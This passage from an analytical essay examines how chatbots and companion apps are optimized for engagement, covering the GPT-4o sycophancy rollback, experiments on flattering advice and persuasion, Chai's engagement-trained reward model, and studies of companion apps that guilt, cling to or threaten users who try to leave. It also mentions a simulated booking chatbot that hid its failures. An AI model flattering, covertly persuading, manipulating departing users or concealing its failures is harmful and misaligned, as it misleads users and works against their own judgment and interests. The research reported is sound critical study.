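In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the café example, this amounts to raising *w*. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers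 had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, praised the company for publishing the account but called the use of thumbs-up data risky: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

Users preferred HH in the tests and then mocked it, probably in part because people in a test rate one answer at a time. A woman who hears from a chatbot that her business plan is brilliant may think it has good judgment, until she sees it say the same about soggy cereal. The people who complained were also the company's most vocal users, so the typical user may have been happy with HH. And HH differed from the earlier version in its memory and access to recent information as well as its manners, so flattery may explain only part of the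 increase in return visits.

The version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was sycophantic too, as chief executive Sam Altman said publicly, but the company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in math, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, reports that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons between answers. People involved in the training said that colleagues credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. One of them called the effect of training on user feedback a "wow" bump (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*).

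Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how often this happens or how many of the crises would have occurred anyway. But they fit one lesson of the simulation, that a model can please most users and be very bad for a few. Nothing suggests, though, that GPT-4o had learned to single out vulnerable people.

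OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange", warned that the safer model, GPT-5, was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, according to Fortune (2026).

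The episode is mixed evidence about how companies behave. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and explained the mistake in more detail than social media companies usually offer. Flattery is also easier to notice than a biased ranking, since anyone can post a chatbot's answer online. But a team responsible for judging the chatbot's manner had noticed the problem before the release, and the company relied on measures of use and approval instead.

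### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

OpenAI's tests measured whether people liked the answers but not how the answers affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

The researchers first compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others with human advisers, and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers used other people's judgments instead of those of Reddit's voters, who may be harsh. The models included GPT-4o, so the exact rates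 may not hold for today's chatbots.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half got a version that took their side about as often as products on the market did, and half got a version that disapproved of what they had done.

| Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved | Change in average rating |
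|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again for such questions | 13% higher |

People also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. Many called it objective or fair, although it had only agreed with them. In two further experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice and its stated source. The agreement affected people's judgment of the quarrel, but a warm, humanlike tone made no difference, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI rather than a person.

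These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore show the difference between being told you were right and being told you were wrong. Part of that difference may come from participants disliking the critical chatbot, and some participants in the live chats may have been in the right. The experiments also asked participants whether they would come back, but didn't track whether they did.

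Even so, the finding is a problem for a company that tracks return visits. In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built for feeds, return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions. This holds only if people can judge what they gained. Someone who leaves a conversation pleased but mistaken will expect the next one to be just as useful.

### What companies say they want now

A little over three months after the failed update, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It wrote, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and a change to how ChatGPT handles personal decisions. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think the question through rather than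 give a verdict. OpenAI said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful enough to come back to.

The part about time is believable, since long conversations cost money. The part about return visits relies on revealed preference, and HH had passed that test. Competition then put more pressure on OpenAI. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on a ranking of model performance in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red", and the company paused side projects to concentrate on its chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that it also delayed its advertising plans. According to the Journal, Altman also wanted OpenAI to make better use of user signals, the kind of data that had contributed to the trouble in April.

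Advertising soon came to ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads, and in February it began showing them to some American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and not to optimize for time spent.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself and expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but worried that later ones would not. Users have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. A company that earns money from that record has a growing incentive to loosen its own rules,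 as Hitzig argued Facebook had done with its early privacy promises.

This prediction about incentives is fair, but ads in a chatbot may not work like ads in a feed. A feed can show an ad after any post, so nearly every extra minute brings in a little money. In a chatbot, a question about running shoes is worth a lot to an advertiser, while an hour spent revising a poem is worth little and costs more to serve. Advertising therefore gives a chatbot company more reason to steer conversations toward things people can buy than to prolong them. In that respect the company resembles a search engine business, whose "fortunate incentives" Harris praised in 2013.

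Anthropic, which makes Claude, took the opposite position that February in *Claude is a space to think*. It promised no ads and no advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and argued that ads would give it a reason to optimize for engagement when the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its published guidelines, Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds to their lives. The promise was also good marketing for Anthropic, which earns its money from businesses and subscribers and ran television commercials mocking ads in chatbots. The company reserved the right to revisit the policy, provided it explained why. As with Netflix, going without ads doesn't remove the incentive to optimize for engagement, because Anthropic needs subscribers to renew, and many business customers pay by the amount of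 text they process.

The newest products weaken two of the advantages that chatbots have over feeds. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a December 2026 Fortune article, reports that the company has just opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half. When an agent sends the first message, that message works like a notification. The user has not stated a goal for the conversation, and the end of the last answer is no longer a stopping point.

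An agent can also save its user's attention, as Simon thought a good information system should. An agent that books a dentist appointment while its user sleeps takes none of the user's time, so hours of use don't measure how good it is. It should be judged by whether it does what the user would have chosen. That can be hard to check. The simulated booking chatbot learned to hide its failures and later to change the customer's mind about going, and people who never see an agent's work have little chance of noticing such behavior.

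### The intention economy and the power to persuade

People reveal more in conversation with a chatbot than they do by clicking on a feed, and this has revived the charge of surveillance. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge predict a market in people's intentions. Companies would work out from conversations what someone plans to do, sell that information to bidders and use the chatbot to influence the plan. In their example, a chatbot remembers that someone feels overworked and suggests booking a ticket for a film they had talked about. The chatbot could tailor the suggestion to the person's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery.

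Chaudhary and Penn support the prediction mainly with what companies have said and built, such as OpenAI's request for data that expresses human intention. This evidence shows that companies are interested but doesn't establish that a market exists. Like Zuboff's, their argument combines the charge that companies sell information about what people intend to do with the charge that they steer those intentions. A company whose chatbot learns that someone is looking for a hotel in Lisbon can sell that fact without changing the person's mind, much as a search engine company does. Steering is the more serious charge, and it depends on how well chatbots persuade people.

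General-purpose chatbots persuade very well in open argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed British participants' political opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model did. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. Conversations can affect actions too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions.

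The duration of the effects is less clear. In the earlier study, between 36% and 42% of the change remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and its effect on giving to charity was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These experiments asked people to argue with a machine, whereas Chaudhary and Penn fear influence that people don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested for such influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

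Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to reach the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

Secrecy is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a company has. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this conclusion. Conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much whether or not the researchers told them beforehand that it would try to persuade them. The conversations reduced belief much less when the AI could not use facts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, separates persuasion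 by reasons from manipulation, much as Susser and colleagues do. So far, chatbots have been most effective at persuading by reasons. That would reassure Zuboff only a little, since a chatbot can also present facts selectively.

The result has limits. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue, and a small average effect can still add up across many people, as it did with Facebook's voting banner. Covert persuasion might also shift far more purchases than votes if a company favored a paying brand, because people who ask a chatbot which toaster to buy usually have no firm opinion and expect it to name one. But a well-designed experiment now counts against the larger fear that a chatbot could change people's convictions while they ask about something else. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli likewise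 found no evidence that AI persuasion has such effects outside studies.

### Which senses of manufactured desire carry over?

The charge of creating wants applies least to a chatbot that waits for a request. Such a chatbot can still create a small want by ending an answer with an offer, as when someone who needed a cover letter ends up asking for five versions. Agents that propose purchases unasked could create larger wants. A company could test whether they do by withholding the proposals from some customers at random and seeing whether those customers ever buy the items on their own.

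The charge that chatbots serve people's impulses against their judgment has better support. People reward agreement in individual answers, yet many disliked the chatbot that resulted. But there is no record of what they wanted beforehand. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants whether they hoped for frankness or comfort, and some people who want comfort still want it on reflection. ChatGPT now lets users choose a personality in advance, with options such as "candid" and "friendly", so they can commit themselves to a preference as they might with a phone lock. Data on how many users choose "candid" and then give the candid answers a thumbs-down would help show how often impulse and judgment conflict.

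Nobody knows whether chatbots alter people's preferences. People who get used to constant agreement might start to find their friends' honesty unpleasant, as the yogurt maker's customers found plain yogurt sour. The persuasion studies don't test this, because they measure opinions about policy, not what people want from a conversation. The training methods could favor such a change if it brought users back, but nobody has shown that they have done so.

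The danger that a chatbot will offer a substitute for what someone needs is more plausible than it first appears, even when the need isn't for company. A woman who has quarreled with her sister needs the quarrel to end. If a flattering chatbot makes her feel better but less willing to apologize and more willing to consult it again, the quarrel may continue and give her more reasons to ask for advice. Experiments on advice provide some support for each step, but they measured intentions after a single conversation. Researchers would have to follow such quarrels for weeks to learn whether people who used a flattering chatbot made up less often and asked for more advice.

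## Do the charges apply to companion chatbots?

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer users a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character to talk to, and their makers earn money by keeping that relationship going. Someone who opens one of these apps for company came for the conversation itself, so there is no point at which the task is done, as there is when someone asks ChatGPT for a cover letter.

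The companion app business is still small. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a TechCrunch article that counted 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025, and reported that they were on track to earn $120 million in 2025. Meta now takes in about that much from advertising every four hours. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) adds that people spend long sessions in these apps but that many users eventually leave. Hundreds of small companies are therefore trying to keep their customers from leaving.

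### How companion apps make money

Most companion apps sell subscriptions and extras, and some show ads. A flat subscription alone gives a company little reason to prolong conversations, but companion apps can also charge for parts of a conversation or put ads next to it. HiWaifu, for example, plays a full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat.

Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app, first as a new user, then while exploring the free version, and finally after paying. The team reviewed the recordings and marked 276 dark patterns, meaning interfaces that deceive or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers sometimes disagreed about whether an ad or a reward counted as a dark pattern, so the total depends on judgment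 and is less informative than the individual features.

A companion chatbot that remembers the name of a user's sister seems more like a friend, and the more it remembers, the more the user loses by leaving. Nir Eyal would call this "investment." The researchers using Paradot got a message that it was creating memories, and when they tapped to see them, they got an offer to upgrade.

The characters also professed a bond with the user almost immediately. Replika keeps a diary in which the character describes what it did while the user was away, and it places the character's picture behind the screen that sells subscriptions. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. It also contains slot machine games. Linky, Replika and Paradot give the relationship a level, which rises as the user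 does certain things and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy".

The desire for company is much older than these apps, but some of the wants they profit from are created wants in Galbraith's sense. Paradot, for example, created the desire to reach the next relationship level with a character by introducing levels. Apps can also create a wish to look after the character. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it, and she wanted to reassure him only because the software had produced this doubt.

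Novels also make people care about characters who do not exist, as Hayek would point out, but readers do not usually have to pay more when a character is upset. Another woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, it blocked her and she had to win it back. This quickly used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. The company profited from these quarrels, though nothing shows that it designed them for this purpose.

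### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Companies seldom publish the details of how they optimize for engagement, but Chai has. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers trained software to choose the replies that kept people chatting.

They started with a small language model and trained it further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a reply was to keep the user talking. The labels for this training came from chat logs, so no human raters were needed. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and unengaging if the conversation ended. Whenever a user sent a message, the first model wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the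 highest estimate.

Suppose a woman writes to a companion chatbot that she ought to go to bed. The three replies and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Possible reply | Estimated chance that she writes back |
|---|---|
| Good night, sleep well. | 5% |
| Good night, and good luck at the interview tomorrow. | 15% |
| Before you go, can I ask you something? | 60% |

A companion chatbot can keep a user awake by continuing to reply, even if nobody instructed it to keep her awake. Training a chatbot to maximize engagement penalizes a kind goodbye because it ends the conversation.

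Chai tested the method on its own users. Conversations were 51% longer on average with a reward model trained on 12 million replies than without one. In a separate test, the researchers followed new users for 30 days and compared reward models that predicted different things. The table shows the change relative to no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Share of users who were active on day 30 |
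|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

As the second row shows, avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it increased return visits about twice as much as choosing replies that users answered. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which session length is a poor measure of what people get from a product and return visits are a better one. Even a company that cares only about retention has some reason to give people replies they like. But the combined model did best, so Chai also had a reason to pursue longer conversations.

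Irvine and colleagues assume that people who keep chatting are enjoying themselves. They did not report whether users were glad of the extra time, slept less, or felt less lonely. Their model was tiny by today's standards, and the paper does not show how Chai trains its chatbots now. But it is still the clearest published case of a companion company making engagement the explicit goal of training.

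### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave and gives the software one more turn.

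The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o simulated the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers mental health support, never did, so companion chatbots can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. Chai's rate is surprising because it was the lowest of the five commercial apps, even though Chai had published a method for prolonging conversations. The audit therefore does not show that training on engagement produces these replies, which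 could also come from the developers' instructions or from models imitating the clingy lovers of romantic fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

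| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the farewell | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user and cannot bear to lose them | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
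| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics tested kept people longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic kept people for an average of 98 seconds instead of 16.

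That tactic, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, kept people in the conversation by making them curious. They did not expect to enjoy the conversation any more than people who had received an ordinary goodbye. The more aggressive replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Guilt did not explain any of the results, perhaps because people feel little guilt toward a chatbot they have known for only 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite. One participant replied by suggesting that they talk again after eight that evening.

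The last column of the table suggests that competition will discourage some tactics but not the most effective one, the hint. People were much more inclined to quit an app whose companion was needy or threatening, but the hint had no measurable effect on their inclination to quit. A company that tested only for complaints and return visits could easily keep using it.

These experiments give better evidence of a conflict between impulse and judgment than any study of general-purpose chatbots so far, because a farewell shows what someone wanted just before the app intervened. But the researchers told participants to say goodbye when their paid time was up, and some may have been happy to continue. Researchers could test this better by studying farewells that users initiate themselves and asking those users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed.

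### Apps that resist being left for good

Quitting a companion app can be harder than signing off for the night. When Rauh and colleagues told the five companions that they were about to cancel and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go, and the characters in Replika and Linky asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away. Each reply came from a single attempt, and another attempt might have produced a different one.

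The message on Character.AI's account-deletion screen is better evidence of what a company intends. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as warning users that they will lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". That wording is part of the interface, so the company cannot blame it on an unpredictable model.

Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had much worse experiences. When one woman visited her boyfriend in another city, her AI companion sent her jealous notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another woman tried to leave a companion that had insulted her and told her what to wear, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. The experience left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created that companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness,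 so the company may only have failed to stop its behavior.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to people. Their interviews show that companions do behave this way, but not how often, because they interviewed only 16 people and recruited some of them through those people's public posts about these relationships. Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, so a chatbot can act like a clingy partner even when the company hasn't sold it as one.

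### Do companions relieve loneliness?

The most serious charge against companion apps is that they substitute for the companionship people need. On this account, a lonely person feels better while chatting but remains lonely, and so keeps coming back.

In short experiments from earlier research by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and felt less lonely after the conversations throughout that week. This seems to have been mainly because they felt heard. But coffee can also relieve tiredness every time and still leave people more tired between cups, so these results don't answer the charge, which is about what happens between conversations.

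Longer experiments have found little benefit or harm. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect overall on their social health or relationships. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

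In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial using ChatGPT rather than a companion app. For four weeks, 981 people used it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end, but they also socialized slightly less with other people. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change.

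The assigned conditions made only small differences. People who had personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Chatbots with a voice at first seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and this result attracted the most attention. But the study had not assigned them to use the chatbot heavily, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

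An invented example shows how comparing loneliness among users and non-users can mislead. In a town of 1,000 people, 100 are lonely. Thirty of them use a companion app, as do 90 of the other 900. At first, 25% of users are lonely, compared with 8% of non-users. The app then cures ten users of their loneliness, which lowers the rate among users to 17%, still about twice the rate among non-users. A survey taken at that point would make the app look harmful even though it had helped people.

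The same problem affects *The Rise of AI Companions*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. People who used Character.AI more intensively overall reported higher well-being, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they also told it a lot about themselves.

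People who have more to confide are likely to feel worse before they open the app, which could explain the link between confiding in a chatbot and lower well-being. Among the 237 participants who also shared their chats, the most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress, suicidal thoughts or drug use. The link also appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, and not when they used people's descriptions of the relationship. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot establish cause. The survey is still evidence against the idea that companion chatbots make up for having few friends. People with fewer close friends and relatives had lower well-being, and using a chatbot for companionship did not appear to narrow that gap.

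A follow-up study improves on this by tracking people over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the app more at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later. But people who used it more at the start tended to use it more at the end, and those who used it more at the end spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower well-being. The strength of the indirect link is roughly the product of its two steps:

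−0.17 (chatbot use and time with people) × 0.14 (time with people and well-being) ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route, a difference of less than one percentile for a typical person. The researchers also measured both steps in the same final survey, so they couldn't tell whether chatting had replaced time with friends or people whose friends had moved away had chatted more.

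Some experimental evidence suggests that companions take time from human relationships, at least for some groups of people. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomized trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues that found this effect in some groups but not in everyone. Rauh and colleagues cite experiments by Hannah Rose Kirk and others in which people felt more distress at being separated from a chatbot when it had shown more relationship-seeking behavior. The charge is right if companions can make people miss them without making them less lonely. The research so far supports each of these effects separately better than it supports the two together. Companions reliably relieve loneliness for an hour but have not been shown to do so for a month, and no experiment has yet shown that people return because the app left them lonely.

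Companion chatbots may be worth having even if they do not cure loneliness. A man who is housebound after a stroke may get an hour of relief every evening from one, much as he might from the radio. The charge is more serious for someone who could have spent that hour with a friend.

### Users who are glad of the relationship

Many users value these relationships when they stop to think about them. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Ten of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were still in their relationships. One of them, an autistic man who felt his family did not understand him, thought his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health. A woman traveling alone sent her companion a photo of where she was, and it recommended a restaurant where it claimed to have eaten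 on a business trip. She knew it had made up the trip, but she no longer felt lonely.

These desires are the users' own by Harry Frankfurt's test, since the users are glad to have them. Some former heavy users' desires would fail that test. Shen and colleagues analyzed users' posts, including those of one who cried about spending so much time on something imaginary, enjoyed it anyway and ended up lonely again. The same app can be a welcome part of one person's life and a compulsion for another, and surveys of average well-being would not show the difference.

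Users' reactions to a change in Replika in 2023 show how much these relationships can matter to people. In February, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay, and chatbots that users had been intimate with for months began refusing sexual roleplay. Many users described something like grief, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention information. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

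The grief is strong evidence that users cared about their companions, and dismissing it would be condescending. It is weaker evidence that the relationships were good for them, because people also miss things that were bad for them. The episode also shows a risk that exists whether or not these desires are authentic. A company that owns someone's partner can change the partner's personality overnight or charge more for access. The users who value the relationship most have the least bargaining power, because they would lose the most by leaving.

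### Attachment, addiction and changed wants

Some users say they are addicted to chatbots. Shen and colleagues collected 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described such addiction, and sorted many of these entries into three types. In the largest group, with 125 entries, users had become absorbed in fictional worlds they created with the chatbot. In another 86, they had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. The researchers attribute all three types to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

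Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described being preoccupied with the chatbot, 23% trying and failing to cut down, and 19% feeling bad without it. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when they did anything else. But people in a new romance can also be preoccupied with each other and miserable apart. Conflict with work, study or the rest of life is a better sign of a disorder, and 32% of these entries mentioned it.

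The study cannot show how common such problems are, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. Some of the people already had other difficulties. In 22 entries, the writer described daydreaming so much that it interfered with daily life, and chatbots had given them a more vivid way to do it.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that research had established neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct chatbot addiction. In psychology, attachment is a bond with a particular individual whom a person seeks out when frightened, relies on for security and cannot easily replace. Enjoying a chatbot or using it every day does not meet that standard. The grief of Replika's users looks closer to attachment, but to establish that, researchers would have to show that users wanted that particular companion and would not have been content with another app.

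The review's conclusion is reasonable for now. It means the case is unproven, but the people on Reddit who cannot stop may still need help. As with social media, "addiction" may turn out to be the right word for a small minority.

There is less evidence that companions alter people's preferences. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves a year later, even after the researchers controlled for initial levels of both. Use may gradually create a taste for artificial company, or these people's lives may already have been changing in ways that made a companion more attractive. One of the Reddit users wrote that they eventually lost interest in everything except their chatbots. This sounds like an altered preference, but it is a single account with no comparison.

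Chai's method could favor such a change without anyone intending it. Its reward model used only the current conversation, but the company also compared models by how many users were active after 30 days. A model that made people less interested in their friends and more interested in the app would do well in that comparison. Krueger and colleagues similarly found that repeated selection can reward slow changes in users. A company that runs such a test already has randomly assigned groups of thousands of people, so it could check for this change by asking both groups, before and after the 30 days, how much they want to see their friends.

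## Which charges have courts and legislators accepted?

Courts and legislators cannot wait for year-long experiments, but they can ask narrower questions than the critics do. A jury has to decide whether a company was careless and whether that harmed the person who sued, not whether apps manufacture desire in general. Courts and legislators have therefore accepted only part of the critique in each legal step so far, usually the part about children.

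### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman whom the court called KGM, or Kaley. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, two years below its minimum age. At school she would run to the bathroom to check her likes, and she developed depression and a distorted view of her body. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), half the award was compensation and half punishment, and Meta's share was 70%. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

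Kaley's lawyers claimed that the companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn people of the danger. A company can address a failure to warn by adding a label, but it has to change the product to address negligent design. The lawyers concentrated on design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields companies from liability for what their users post. Users had posted the pictures in Kaley's feed, but the companies had built the infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Her lawyers called the result a "digital casino", so the jury heard nearly the original critique of persuasive design.

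Design and content are hard to separate. Infinite scroll wouldn't hold anyone's attention without something worth seeing, and Kaley said she had constantly compared herself with other people, whose posts are content. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the defense repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. The appeal may well depend on where the court draws the line between the two.

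Mark Zuckerberg appealed to revealed preference in his testimony, but the jury also saw a Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The jury did not clear the company in this case, which concerned a child, though jurors may have accepted his argument in general.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

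The verdict is about Kaley alone and can't show how many other children are in her position. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her suffering, a standard that allows for other causes. The defense pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. A California civil verdict requires only nine of the twelve jurors to find a claim more likely true than not. The jury's finding is compatible with the experiments in which adults felt only slightly better after leaving a platform, because a small average effect can include a few people who are badly harmed.

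Meta's $4.2 million share of the award is about what it earned from advertising every nine minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But the trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar lawsuits are worth, and about 2,000 others were pending. If each ended in an award as large as the full award in this one, the total would be $12 billion.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, far more than the Los Angeles award, for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. A state can accuse a company of deception without a theory of where desires come from.

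### The European case against TikTok

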